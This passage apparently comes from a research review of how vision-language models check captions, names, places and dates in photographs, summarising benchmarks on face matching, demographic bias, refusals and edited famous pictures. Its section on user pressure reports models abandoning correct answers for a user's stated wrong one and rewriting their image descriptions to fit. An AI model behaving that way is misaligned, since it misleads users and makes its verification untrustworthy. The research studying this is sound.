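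Some of the gap may come from errors in the answer key. On five articles that all four annotators read, they gave the correct place in 80% of cases and the correct date in only 56%. If many of the dates labelled true are wrong, a model that correctly rejects them is marked wrong. Peterka and Bohacek report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models accepted wrong dates or rejected right ones.

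However, tests with actual photographs show the same gap. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 pictures from 80 countries, avoiding landmarks and readable text. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right country for 77% of them and the right month for 24%, even though there are far fewer months to choose from. Human experts in geology and geography did worse on countries (68%) but better on months (46%).

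*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on photographs from *The New York Times*. The models gave the exact location in 16% to 33% of cases and the exact date in 1% to 3%. The size of that gap is less informative than its direction, because an exact date is a much stricter target.

A photograph usually contains more evidence of place than of date. Buildings, road signs and the language on shopfronts differ between countries but stay the same for years. Light and vegetation can indicate the season but not the year. With little evidence of date, models may rely on a photograph's style. In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 which of two colour photographs was older, and it was right 77% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57% when they converted the newer photograph to greyscale, and rose to 86% when they converted the older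 one instead.

The best models can do well at dating photographs when the differences in date are large. In *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026), a test of 370 pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.88 out of 1 for the year and 0.85 for the location. But the scoring gives partial credit for a nearby year, and the pictures come from a guessing game and span more than 120 years, so cars and clothes often narrow down the decade. The flood photograph from Padang, by contrast, was only twenty months old when news outlets reused it.

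## Testing claims about who is in the picture

A vision-language model can check a person's name by recalling the face from its training data or by comparing the face with another photograph. Researchers test these abilities separately. Questions about celebrities depend on recall, so a false acceptance means that the model recalled the face incorrectly or accepted the name because the question suggested it. Face-matching tests use no names. The model judges whether two photographs show the same person, and a false acceptance means that it missed the differences between two faces.

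In tests on private individuals, the model can't know the people from training, so the researcher supplies reference photographs with a name and then asks whether that person is in a new picture. A false acceptance can result from a similar face, or from clothes or a room that also appear in the reference photographs.

### Famous faces

Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), in *FaceXBench*, gave 28 models 300 multiple-choice questions about celebrities, with four options each. The best open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-76B, both got 68.7% right. GPT-4o could compare faces, scoring higher than either of them (78%) at matching clear photographs of the same person, but it named the right celebrity 28% of the time, about what guessing would give.

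GPT-4o may have declined to answer celebrity questions. Narayan and colleagues found that it often declined questions about age, gender and race, and they marked any reply without a recognisable option as wrong. But GPT-4o must have picked an option at least some of the time, because a model that refused every celebrity question would have scored close to zero.

Multiple-choice questions, like the ranking test on news photographs, can't measure false acceptance because a model that picks the true name could still say yes to the others if asked about each one separately. Yes-or-no questions with a false celebrity name are less common. MME's results on actors date from 2023, and Vo and colleagues' 2026 test doesn't score true and false names separately, so neither gives a false-acceptance rate for famous faces that applies to current models.

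### Two photographs, one question

Dedicated face-recognition systems convert each face into a list of numbers and accept two faces as the same person if the similarity between their lists passes a threshold. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) compared two such systems with open vision-language models. They asked the vision-language models, "Are these two images of the same person?" Each dataset had 6,000 pairs of images, half of which showed the same person. The table gives accuracy for four of the vision-language models and for the better of the dedicated systems, IResNet-50.

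| Model | Ordinary photographs | Different poses | Thirty years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 66.0% |
| Valley2 | 92.9% | 74.6% | 60.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.1% | 71.2% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| IResNet-50 | 99.8% | 92.1% | 98.3% |

The gap is widest for photographs taken decades apart, where InternVL3-38B did little better than guessing. This matters for news pictures because the reference photograph of a politician that is easiest to find may be an old portrait.

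LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50% on all six datasets in the main comparison, so it almost certainly gave every pair the same answer. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether that answer was yes or no. They left out commercial models because the datasets' licences didn't allow their use.

### What a strict threshold costs

If a model gives a similarity score instead of a yes or no, researchers can choose the threshold afterwards. They set it so that only a certain share of different-person pairs passes, then count how many same-person pairs fall below it. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues did this for four open models in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (August 2026), using 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the dataset behind the "ordinary photographs" column above. Each model gave a score from 0 to 1 and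 a written justification.

The equal error rate in the next table is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts different-person pairs as often as it misses same-person pairs. The last two columns give the share of same-person pairs missed at stricter thresholds.

| Model | Equal error rate | Missed at F = 0.1% | Missed at F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
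| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| Ovis2.6-30B | 3.0% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 63.6% |
| AdaFace (dedicated system) | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

Gemma 4 is good at this task. With a threshold that wrongly accepts one different-person pair in a thousand, it recognises 93% of same-person pairs. When the threshold accepts only one in ten thousand, it misses more than a fifth of same-person pairs, partly because the models mostly give scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few options for a strict threshold.

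According to the table, Gemma 4 has a lower equal error rate than AdaFace, and Estrada-Real and colleagues conclude that a combination of vision-language models can beat dedicated systems. But AdaFace's results look wrong. Its miss rate barely changes between F = 0.01% and F = 5.6%, although a threshold that accepts over 500 times as many pairs of different people should also accept many more borderline pairs of the same person. About one same-person pair in twenty must have scored too low for either threshold, perhaps because the software cropped the wrong face or failed to align it. The vision-language models received the uncropped photographs, so such errors would not have affected them.

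Other results for dedicated systems are much better. IResNet-50 got 99.8% of LFW pairs right, and *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, reports that the best systems have a miss rate below 1% at F = 0.01%. According to the same paper, identity-checking requirements set a maximum F of 0.01% and recommend a miss rate below 5%. No model in the table meets both limits.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also passed the scores of two models to a third, which gave a final score. The best combination had an equal error rate of 1.2%, slightly better than Gemma 4 alone, but at F = 0.01% it missed 22% of same-person pairs, slightly more than Gemma 4 alone. Adding the two models' written justifications, such as descriptions of matching eyebrows and jawlines, changed the results very little.

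These false-match rates are probably lower than they would be for misleading captions, because Estrada-Real and colleagues don't mention selecting lookalikes for the different-person pairs. Many pairs may differ in obvious ways such as age or gender.

### Gender and ethnicity

A threshold that works well on average can let through far more false matches for one group than for another. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) measured this in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* for eight small open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They dropped a ninth, which produced only two different scores. They used two datasets, IJB-C and RFW. Each IJB-C comparison involves about 20 pictures of each person on average, and the researchers averaged the scores. RFW, which balances four ethnic groups, averages fewer than four pictures per person. The table gives equal error rates on RFW for the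 three best models, with a separate threshold for each group.

| Model | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 35.3% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.6% | 24.4% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9% | 26.3% | 34.5% | 32.6% |

All eight models had their highest error rate on African faces. The differences between groups are even larger when every group has the same threshold, as in ordinary use. FaceLLM-8B's false-acceptance rate then ranges from about 13% for the group with the fewest false matches to 60% for the group with the most, calculated from the published gap and ratio between groups. FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate of the eight and the only one trained specially on faces.

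On IJB-C, by contrast, Caucasian faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight models, but the gaps were smaller than on RFW. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, had an error rate of 9.1% for Caucasian faces and 6.3% for African ones. With only 670 comparisons between African faces, a gap of that size could be due to chance. RFW has 6,000 comparisons per group, so its much larger gaps are better evidence.

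The earlier yes-or-no test by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also included RFW. Seven of the eight vision-language models they tested on it were least accurate on African faces, which were also the hardest group in the score-based test. All eight were most accurate on Caucasian faces, whereas the score-based test found the lowest error rates mostly for Asian faces. IResNet-50 scored between 97.7% and 99.3% on all four groups, so faces in RFW are not inherently hard to match.

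Gender had less effect on error rates. Only one of the two datasets, IJB-C, has gender labels. On that dataset, seven of the eight models had higher error rates for women than for men, but the gap was never more than 3.8 percentage points, and for Qwen2-VL-7B it was 0.1.

Even the average error rates are high. When Öztürk and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on IJB-C, it recognised 60% of same-person pairs with the threshold set for F = 1%, and only 26% with the threshold set for F = 0.1%. Gemma 4 did far better on LFW, but the two datasets differ too much to show how much of the improvement comes from a better model.

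### Finding a private individual

MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, two methods from 2024, teach a vision-language model to recognise a user's friends or belongings from a few pictures. For each subject, MyVLM trains a small detector that works from a summary of the whole image. Yo'LLaVA adds a new word for the subject to the model's vocabulary and trains the model to use it. In their original tests, MyVLM rejected 90.9% of pictures without the subject and Yo'LLaVA rejected 89.8%.

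In *Personalization Toolkit*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from videos of people and their possessions. Some pictures show the subject, while others come from videos of different subjects or from moments in the same video when the subject is out of view. The researchers also had GPT-4o generate lookalikes that differ from the real subject in specific details and appear in new surroundings.

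MyVLM's accuracy fell to 14.6% on pictures from other videos and 4.7% on pictures from the same video. PeKit, the researchers' own method, reached 99.9% and 96.0%. The table converts all the results into the share of pictures in which each method detected the subject, so the first column of figures shows hit rates and the others show false-acceptance rates.

| Method | Subject present | Absent, other video | Absent, same video | AI-generated lookalike |
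|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyVLM | 88.1% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Yo'LLaVA | 87.1% | 15.6% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| PeKit | 69.0% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

MyVLM detected the subject more often when it was out of view than when it was visible. Seifi and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on the scene. Training pictures of a man in his kitchen also show the kitchen, so a detector that works from the whole image can learn to recognise the kitchen instead of the man. A system with this weakness might confirm that a named minister is in a picture because it recognises the ministry's press room.

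PeKit avoids the problem by removing the background. One program cuts the subject out of each reference photograph, and a second, DINOv2, turns the cut-out into a list of numbers. In a new picture, PeKit draws boxes around the objects it finds and converts each box in the same way. If the similarity between a box and a stored subject is above 0.75, PeKit marks the box in colour and gives the language model the subject's name. The language model then describes the picture or answers questions about it. Any tendency to answer yes can't affect whether the subject is identified, because the language model doesn't make that decision.

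Because its threshold is strict, PeKit missed 31% of the pictures in which the subject was present. When a picture had to show two particular subjects, PeKit found both in only 45% of cases, compared with 84% for Yo'LLaVA. But Yo'LLaVA also accepted 75% of the pictures that didn't show the pair, compared with 0.2% for PeKit.

PeKit loses its advantage with lookalikes, accepting 41% of them. It also has the lowest hit rate, so it is the worst at separating real subjects from lookalikes, with a d' of about 0.7, compared with 1.3 for MyVLM and 1.4 for Yo'LLaVA. Seifi and colleagues suggest that methods that use the whole image are slightly better at noticing the artificial style of the generated pictures. If so, those methods' lead might not carry over to real photographs of similar-looking people. PeKit's 41% still matters, because a false caption often names someone who resembles the person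 in the picture.

### People and possessions

None of these figures is an error rate for faces alone. MyVLM's original dataset consists of 29 objects. Yo'LLaVA's has 40 subjects, including objects, buildings and people. The videos in the harder test show people such as Casey and Nikki, but also objects such as Nikki's car, Alex's hat and Reynard's work chair. Seifi and colleagues don't report results for people and objects separately.

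PeKit treats a person much like any other object. It cuts the whole "man" or "woman" out of a reference photograph, so the numbers it stores probably reflect clothes and hair as well as the face. This may work within one set of home videos, where people often wear the same things, but a news archive can show a politician in hundreds of outfits. DINOv2 is also a general image program with no special training on faces.

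A later method, *Gate-and-Merge* (Ding and Yao, 2026), gives each subject a small set of extra model weights and switches them on only when they seem relevant. Ding and Yao tested it on 118 subjects, including celebrities, objects and cartoon characters, with ten pictures of each subject and ten similar pictures without it. The weights switch on if the picture resembles the subject or if the question includes the subject's name. Naming someone who is not in the picture therefore still switches on that person's weights. To teach the model to say no in such cases, Ding and Yao also train it on about 100 similar-looking pictures per subject, with answers stating that the subject is absent.

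### Asking a general model directly

Most chatbot users can't retrain the model and just upload pictures with their question. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 general models without retraining them, on 111 people, animals, objects and fictional characters. It gave each model either two reference photographs or a short written description of the subject, then asked whether the subject was in a new picture. It replaced each name with a made-up label so that the models couldn't use what they had learned in training about the people, most of whom were film characters.

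These models tended to answer no. Kim and colleagues compared accuracy on pictures with and without the subject, for every model, for both kinds of introduction, and with and without ten turns of unrelated conversation in between. In 72 of the 92 combinations, the models did better when the subject was absent. But the pictures without the subject may have been easy. Some of those for animals, for example, showed a different species. When Kim and colleagues also used animals of the same species, models with only a written description did much worse, while models with reference photographs still did well. They did not run a similar test with people who look alike.

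Six models averaged 71.5% accuracy on recognition questions with one reference photograph and only 73.3% with five, but 77.1% with a single sentence describing the subject. The models were apparently better at checking a list of features than at comparing pictures. However, a description such as "a man with grey hair and glasses" fits many people, so descriptions will be least reliable when the person pictured is someone else who looks like the subject.

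Newer models still confuse one person with another. Kim, Lhim and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, used crowded pictures that show the subject next to similar people or objects. Each question had four options, including the one a model would choose if it mistook somebody else for the subject. That was the most common error across the models tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80% and 78% of the purely visual questions right. The subject was always present, so the test doesn't measure whether models confirm people who aren't there.

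### When a model won't identify anyone

Some models decline to answer questions about who is in a picture. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet gave evasive answers, while Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash did not. One open model, InternVL2.5-78B, also refused. Most refusals concerned people, and the most evasive model refused up to 2,237 of 7,501 questions. Commercial models did better than open ones at recognising animals (73% against 69%) and objects (79% against 76%), but worse with people (69% against 74%). Refusals probably explain much of their lower score on people.

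Kim and colleagues conclude that the commercial models treat identity as a matter of privacy. They infer this from the models' replies, which may not match a provider's written rules and can change between versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, often refused to answer, whereas 3.7 Sonnet more often described what was visible without naming anyone. The researchers didn't count such descriptions as refusals, so their figures understate how often the models avoided the question. Several commercial models still refused many of WorldVQA's questions about people in January 2026, but most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's 2025 test named a pope.

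Supplying a name doesn't necessarily prevent a refusal. GPT-4V refused MME's questions about actors even though each question contained a name. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the user introduced the person with reference photographs and a made-up label. The models only had to compare pictures, but some still refused. Neither study asked the same questions with and without a name, so neither measured the effect of supplying one.

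A refusal is not a hallucination, because it contains no claim that anything is in the picture. It is also not a correct "no", even when the name is false, because the model might have refused in the same way if the name had been true, and the user still doesn't know whether the caption is right.

A model's score depends on how the test counts refusals. Leaving them out is especially risky with faces, because a model may refuse mainly when it recognises someone. The remaining answers would then mostly be about people it doesn't recognise, and a yes would be less reliable than the model's overall record suggests. Testers can check for this by reporting refusals separately for true and false names.

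## Famous events, wrong captions and users who insist

A vision-language model can encounter a false name in a question, in a caption, or from a user who insists on it after the model has given a different answer. A question such as "Does this show the Yalta Conference?" leaves open whether the name is right, while a caption presents it as fact. Most tests so far have used questions. The best evidence on captions comes from photographs of famous people and events. For users who insist, it comes from clocks, pathology slides and maths problems, which involve no named entities.

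### Altering pictures that models know

For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to change one thing in each of a set of well-known news and sports photographs, film stills, paintings and memes. A viewer could detect the change only by knowing what the picture shows. They added George Orwell, who died in 1950, to the photographers at the edge of a photograph of Diego Maradona lifting the 1986 World Cup, and put a jet airliner into a campaign print from 1900.

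The collection has 1,507 altered pictures and 474 originals. In 148 of the altered pictures, the change contradicts no known fact, as when an unnamed face takes Orwell's place. Models rarely noticed these changes, so they probably didn't rely on traces of editing to detect the others.

The researchers asked 36 models whether each picture was real or fake, and why. In a second version, they first told the models to check the people, event and era against known historical facts. Another model graded the explanations. The last column of the table gives the share of altered pictures that a model called fake while correctly identifying what had changed. In each cell, the first figure is for the plain question and the second is for the version with the instruction to check.

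| Model | Altered pictures called fake | Originals called real | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.3% → 80.5% | 94.7% → 88.2% | 46.6% → 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.9% → 61.0% | 95.8% → 91.6% | 19.8% → 36.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.5% → 61.7% | 95.6% → 92.2% | 24.4% → 34.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% → 83.9% | 44.3% → 34.0% | 11.7% → 19.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 12.1% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 91.1% | 6.0% → 13.3% |

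Gemini was the only one of the 36 models to identify the change in more than half of the altered pictures. The instruction to check made Gemini more likely to call a picture altered but no better at telling altered pictures from originals, since its d' was 2.0 with either prompt. GPT-5.6's d' rose slightly, from 1.5 to 1.7.

Changes to people were the hardest to catch. With the plain question, Gemini identified 79.2% of the changes to objects but only 27.5% of the changes to people, and no other model reached 10% on people. Bao and colleagues argue that the models often had the necessary knowledge. When given only the name, event and date as text, GPT-5.6, Gemini and Kimi K3 correctly ruled out the person's presence in 80% to 84% of cases. This is weak evidence because the right answer was always no, and a model with only 2 billion parameters scored 100%, presumably by answering no every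 time.

### Naming people who are no longer there

In 132 pictures, the editor replaced a famous person's face with an invented one. When the researchers asked who was in the picture, Kimi K2.6 named the missing person in 72.7% of its answers, Gemini in 68.2%, Kimi K3 in 62.1% and GPT-5.6 in 38.6%. The question contained no name, so the models must have inferred it from the rest of the picture.

One example is the 1948 photograph of Harry Truman holding up a newspaper that wrongly announced his defeat. In a version with Truman's face replaced, Kimi K3 still listed him as the central figure. When given only the face, it answered that the man wasn't Truman. When asked whether the whole photograph was real, it again answered that the man wasn't Truman, but called the picture a genuine press photograph.

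Both models sometimes judged a picture real even though they could recognise its changed face as wrong. When Kimi K3 saw each face alone, it could tell the original from the replacement in 55 of 119 pairs, but it judged 63.6% of the corresponding full pictures real. Gemini told the faces apart in 81 pairs and judged 29.6% of the corresponding full pictures real.

In a small test of current models, Bao and colleagues asked "Is this [name]?" about 40 recognisable real faces, using both the right name and the name of someone else of the same gender, who didn't have to be a lookalike. Kimi K3 said yes to 10.0% of the wrong names and 87.5% of the right ones, and Qwen3.6-27B to 0% and 82.5%. Both false-acceptance rates are low, but with only 40 faces, Kimi K3's true rate could be from about 3% to 24%. In a related test of face pairs, GPT-5.6 said no to 112 of 119 correct names, which the researchers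 treat as a refusal to identify people.

A familiar setting may be a bigger risk in caption checking than a clear view of the wrong face, because models may rely on the surrounding scene, as MyVLM did.

### Recognising the scene and missing the change

Models were less likely to catch a change to the people in a picture if they recognised the scene. Bao and colleagues asked each model separately whether it recognised each picture, then compared its answers with whether it had caught the change. Across the 24 models that recognised at least half of the pictures, the odds of catching a change were 0.65 times as high in recognised scenes as in others, after adjusting for the kind of picture and how prominent the change was. At that ratio, a model that catches 60% of the changes in scenes it doesn't recognise would catch about 49% in scenes it does.

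The 95% confidence interval is 0.51 to 0.82, and 20 of the 24 models showed an effect in the same direction. For changes to objects, places, text and other details, the odds ratio was 0.89, and its difference from 1 could easily be due to chance.

Famous pictures may differ from obscure ones in other ways that make changes harder to see, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They took 145 pictures in which the changed person was away from the main figures and cropped out most of the recognisable scene. They added a true caption with the event and date so that the models still had that information. Kimi K3 labelled 62.8% of the altered crops as fake, compared with 35.9% of the full pictures. Its accuracy on originals fell only from 92.9% to 86.5%.

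Balanced accuracy rose for all 21 models that recognised at least half of the pictures and caught at least 10% of the changes, though Gemini gained only 0.2 points. The same true caption helped little with the full picture, where no model identified the change in more than two additional cases.

Cropping also makes the inserted person a larger part of the picture, which could help a model even if recognition played no role. Eleven models that recognised few of the pictures gained almost nothing from the same crops. But most of them were small and may not have known the inserted people either, so their results don't rule out an effect of size.

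### A caption for the wrong event

Bao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 false captions for the 145 altered pictures and for 93 originals. Each caption named another famous event of the same kind, within fifteen years of the real one but in a different location and with no participants in common. They put the caption first, labelled as context, then told the model to check the people, event and era and decide whether the picture was authentic or manipulated.

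The table compares the results with those for no caption and with a true caption. The d' values are calculated from the published percentages, which for the first two conditions are based on 98 originals instead of 93.

| Model | Caption | Altered pictures called fake | Originals called real | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 73.1% | 84.7% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | True | 77.9% | 72.4% | 1.4 |
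| Gemini 3.8 Flash | False | 93.8% | 19.4% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | None | 53.8% | 84.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | True | 57.2% | 85.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | False | 91.0% | 16.1% | 0.4 |

With a false caption, both models flagged more of the altered pictures, but they also rejected more than 80% of the originals. They became worse at telling the two apart, and they didn't identify the actual changes any more often.

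Gemini adopted the falsely named event in 80.8% of its answers and explicitly disputed it in 30.1%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have done both. GPT-5.6 adopted the false event in 84.1% of its answers and explicitly disputed it in 10.9%.

If the models had simply agreed with the caption, they would have called the pictures real. Most likely, they treated the named event as correct, detected that the people or setting didn't match it, and therefore labeled the picture as not real. Bao and colleagues similarly conclude that the models detected a conflict between the caption and the scene they had learned, rather than the editing.

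This is the wrong conclusion for an out-of-context photograph. The warning that something doesn't fit would help a fact-checker, but calling the photograph fake could lead people to dismiss real evidence. Grok made a similar mistake about a real photograph of the Glasgow fire.

The format of the test encouraged this error. The models had to start with "real" or "fake", so they could only point out a wrong caption in the explanation that followed. The researchers also never asked whether the picture showed the named event, so 80.8% and 84.1% are not false-acceptance rates.

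The results may not apply to ordinary news photographs either. Each model recognised more than 87% of a larger set of altered pictures that included these 145, so it could usually compare the caption with a scene it knew from training. A model that has never seen a particular flooded street cannot make that comparison, and may accept a false caption without detecting a conflict.

Even a caption that doesn't contradict the picture can mislead a model. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven older open models a picture, a multiple-choice question about it and a caption that didn't contain the answer. With the caption added, the models got wrong 3.4% to 13.6% of the questions they had answered correctly from the picture alone. The questions were about details such as the colour of a flag, so these rates don't apply directly to names.

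### A user's opinion about a famous picture

Gemini and GPT-5.6 responded very differently to an opinion than to a false caption. In another test of the originals, Bao and colleagues said they thought the picture looked AI-generated and the faces looked off, then asked whether it was fake. Gemini called 99.4% of the originals real and GPT-5.6 called 99.2% real, both slightly more than when the researchers gave no opinion.

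Other models changed their answers to match the opinion. Gemma 3 12B labeled 83.1% of the originals as real without the opinion and 10.1% with it. Of the 36 models, 17 still labeled at least 90% of the originals as real.

A model can therefore ignore a user's suspicion and still be misled by a caption. The two tests don't isolate the effect of stating something as fact, because they used different instructions and only the caption changed which event the model had to check. Also, the user's suspicion was about whether the picture was genuine, not who or what it showed.

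### A user who says the model is wrong

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give up correct answers when a user asserts a wrong one. Their 462 questions covered clock times, yes-or-no questions about pathology images, maths problems with figures, and photographs paired with questions about racial stereotypes. For each of five models, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without pressure.

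They then added one of five sentences. The plainest was "The answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The others presented the same answer as the user's belief, the user's firm conviction, an expert's judgment or the view of everyone the user had consulted. The sentence came either in the same message as the question, before the model had given any answer, or in a second message, after the model had answered correctly.

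The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed to the user's wrong one.

| Model | Same message: plain statement | Same message: average of five | Second message: plain statement | Second message: average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9% | 43.4% | 68.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 40.1% | 60.4% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
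| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.7% | 36.9% | 31.3% | 10.8% |

Grok gave in to users much less often once it had committed to an answer, while Claude and Gemini gave in more often. A single figure for "user pressure" would hide this difference.

The plain statement worked best, averaging 57.9% across models when it was in the same message and 51.7% when it was in a second one. Expressing complete conviction averaged only 24%. This may be because "The answer is 3:45" reads like part of the task, while "I am absolutely convinced" marks the claim as someone's opinion. Captions usually take the plain form too. The plain statement also had the highest average when Islam and colleagues tried three other wordings of each sentence.

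### How much of this is lost knowledge?

Some of the correct answers must have been guesses. Without pressure, the models got only 53% to 66% of the pathology questions right, and random guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.4 Mini got 83 of 150 right. If it could answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, it could answer about 16 and got the other 67 right by chance. So when a model gives up a correct answer because someone offers another, it may be dropping a guess rather than an answer based on the image.

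The pathology questions also had the highest reversal rates. When the user objected in a second message, Claude switched to the wrong answer in 95.5% of cases, GPT-5.4 Mini in 85.8% and Gemini in 59.0%. On the stereotype questions, the same models switched in 0.9%, 17.6% and 1.4% of cases.

Islam and colleagues also looked at 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly, where fewer of the answers should be guesses. When the pressure was in the same message as the question, the models' reasoning gave in to the pressure in 55% of cases for Mistral, 34% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 24% for Claude, 17% for Grok and 6% for Gemini. These rates are lower than those for the full sets, but the models rank in the same order.

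The study never simply repeats the question, so it can't show how many answers would have changed anyway. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) partly fills this gap with a test of small models on general visual questions. Two follow-up messages only ask the model to reconsider, and a third offers a false answer. Of the 28,590 answers that changed after the third message, 86% changed to the false answer offered. The suggestion therefore steers models toward a particular wrong answer, beyond making their answers less stable. But the test stops at the first change, and many answers may have changed after the first two messages, before the false answer was offered.

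### What the written reasoning shows

Islam and colleagues had other models judge the written reasoning, and found that when a model gave the user's wrong answer, its reasoning was nearly always wrong too.

On the clock questions, the model nearly always changed its description of the picture first. After reading the hands correctly, it redescribed them to fit the time the user gave. On the stereotype questions, the model more often started by accepting what the user said. These labels are rough, because the people checking them agreed only moderately on where the change began.

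The researchers then tested whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers. They took questions on which a model had given way to all five sentences and replaced its new reasoning with its earlier, correct reasoning, leaving the user's claim in place. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of 144 cases on maths problems, but in only 31.4% of 102 on pathology, where the model usually still accepted the user's claim despite having the correct reasoning.

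A detailed description is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is right if the user has already suggested that answer. If models treat news photographs as they treated the clocks, a user who insists that a photo shows City A may get a description of buildings that fits City A.

### What carries over to names

The user-pressure studies didn't include disputes over a named person, place or event, so their reversal rates can't be used as estimates for wrong captions. The contrast between pathology and stereotype questions suggests that pressure works best when a model has low confidence in its answer. A model would then be easier to mislead about an unfamiliar street or a blurred face than about a famous landmark, but this remains to be tested on photographs of named people, places and events.

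Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for different things. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) counts any switch between two moral verdicts after a user disagrees as sycophancy, including switches that would have happened without the disagreement. Hong and Quan (2026) use the term in *To See or To Please* for models that answer questions about a blank image without any user pressure.

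A test to separate the three influences would have to use the same photograph and the same wrong name in a question, a caption and a user's objection. It would also need true names in all three forms to measure hit rates.

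## Why models say yes

Two explanations fit most false confirmations. The first is that the model fails to recognize the person or place in the photograph. It may have information about that person or place under the correct name, but it doesn't connect the photograph with that information, so it can't detect that the name in the question is wrong. The second is that the name in the question or its yes-or-no form determines the answer, whatever the photograph shows.

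A false yes requires more than failed recognition, because a model that recognises nothing could reject every name, and Claude Opus 5 rejected more than half of the true claims in GeoVerify. Either the decoy must also resemble the right answer, the model must have a low threshold for saying yes, or the text must influence its answer more than the picture does.

### What each explanation predicts

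Better recognition should raise d' (sensitivity). If the text only adds a constant push towards yes, removing that push should change c (response bias) but not d'. *Represented but misread* found roughly this pattern. Changing the stated share of AI-written texts moved c by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14.

But a model could also answer some questions from the text alone. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 80% and a false-acceptance rate of 10%, which gives a d' of 2.1 and a c of +0.2. If it then ignores the photograph half of the time and says yes, its hit rate rises to 90% and its false-acceptance rate to 55%. Its d' falls to 1.2 and its c to −0.7, although its ability to recognise what is in a photograph has not changed. A low d' therefore does not prove that a model is poor at recognition.

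According to *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), a real remedy has to suppress hallucinated yes answers and leave correct ones intact. If both become less frequent, the remedy may only have made the model less likely to say yes in general.

### Finding a clue

Min and colleagues tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering, and edited that reasoning to find out what it lacked. Misidentifying the subject caused 76.3% of the models' errors on factual questions, and naming the subject fixed 84.9% of those errors.

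Researchers chose pictures whose subject a model had named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so the model evidently knew the subject but didn't always recognise it. They cut off a failed attempt just before the first wrong name, inserted some text and had the model continue from there. Inserting a distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify a painted figure as Saint Peter, raised the share of correct answers by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing. A general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points.

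GPT-6.1 Sol was given the right answer when it proposed the clues, and the researchers kept only those that let another model name the subject without seeing the picture. The experiment therefore shows that models can use a clue once it is in their reasoning, but not that they could have found it themselves.

Min and colleagues then tried to teach models to find clues. Their training method, ClueRL, rewards a model for a correct answer and gives an extra reward to the words in its reasoning that mention a clue. Averaged over three naming tests, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 35.6% to 37.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Rewarding correct answers alone produced more than half of the gains. None of the subjects in the tests appeared in the training pictures, so the models had not just memorised more names.

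If ClueRL improves recognition, it should also raise d' when a yes-or-no question supplies a name. Min and colleagues' benchmarks for naming, factual knowledge and general reasoning don't measure this. But a model trained to look for clues might find false ones that support whatever name the question contains.

### Knowing the name but not using it

A model can recognise the subject of a picture and still fail to use the information it has about that subject. For *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built PopVQA, a collection of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They first asked each model to name the subjects and kept only those it named correctly. They then asked factual questions in two forms, one that named the subject ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and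 one that showed the picture instead ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

| Model | Subjects identified | Accuracy, subject named | Accuracy, subject pictured | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
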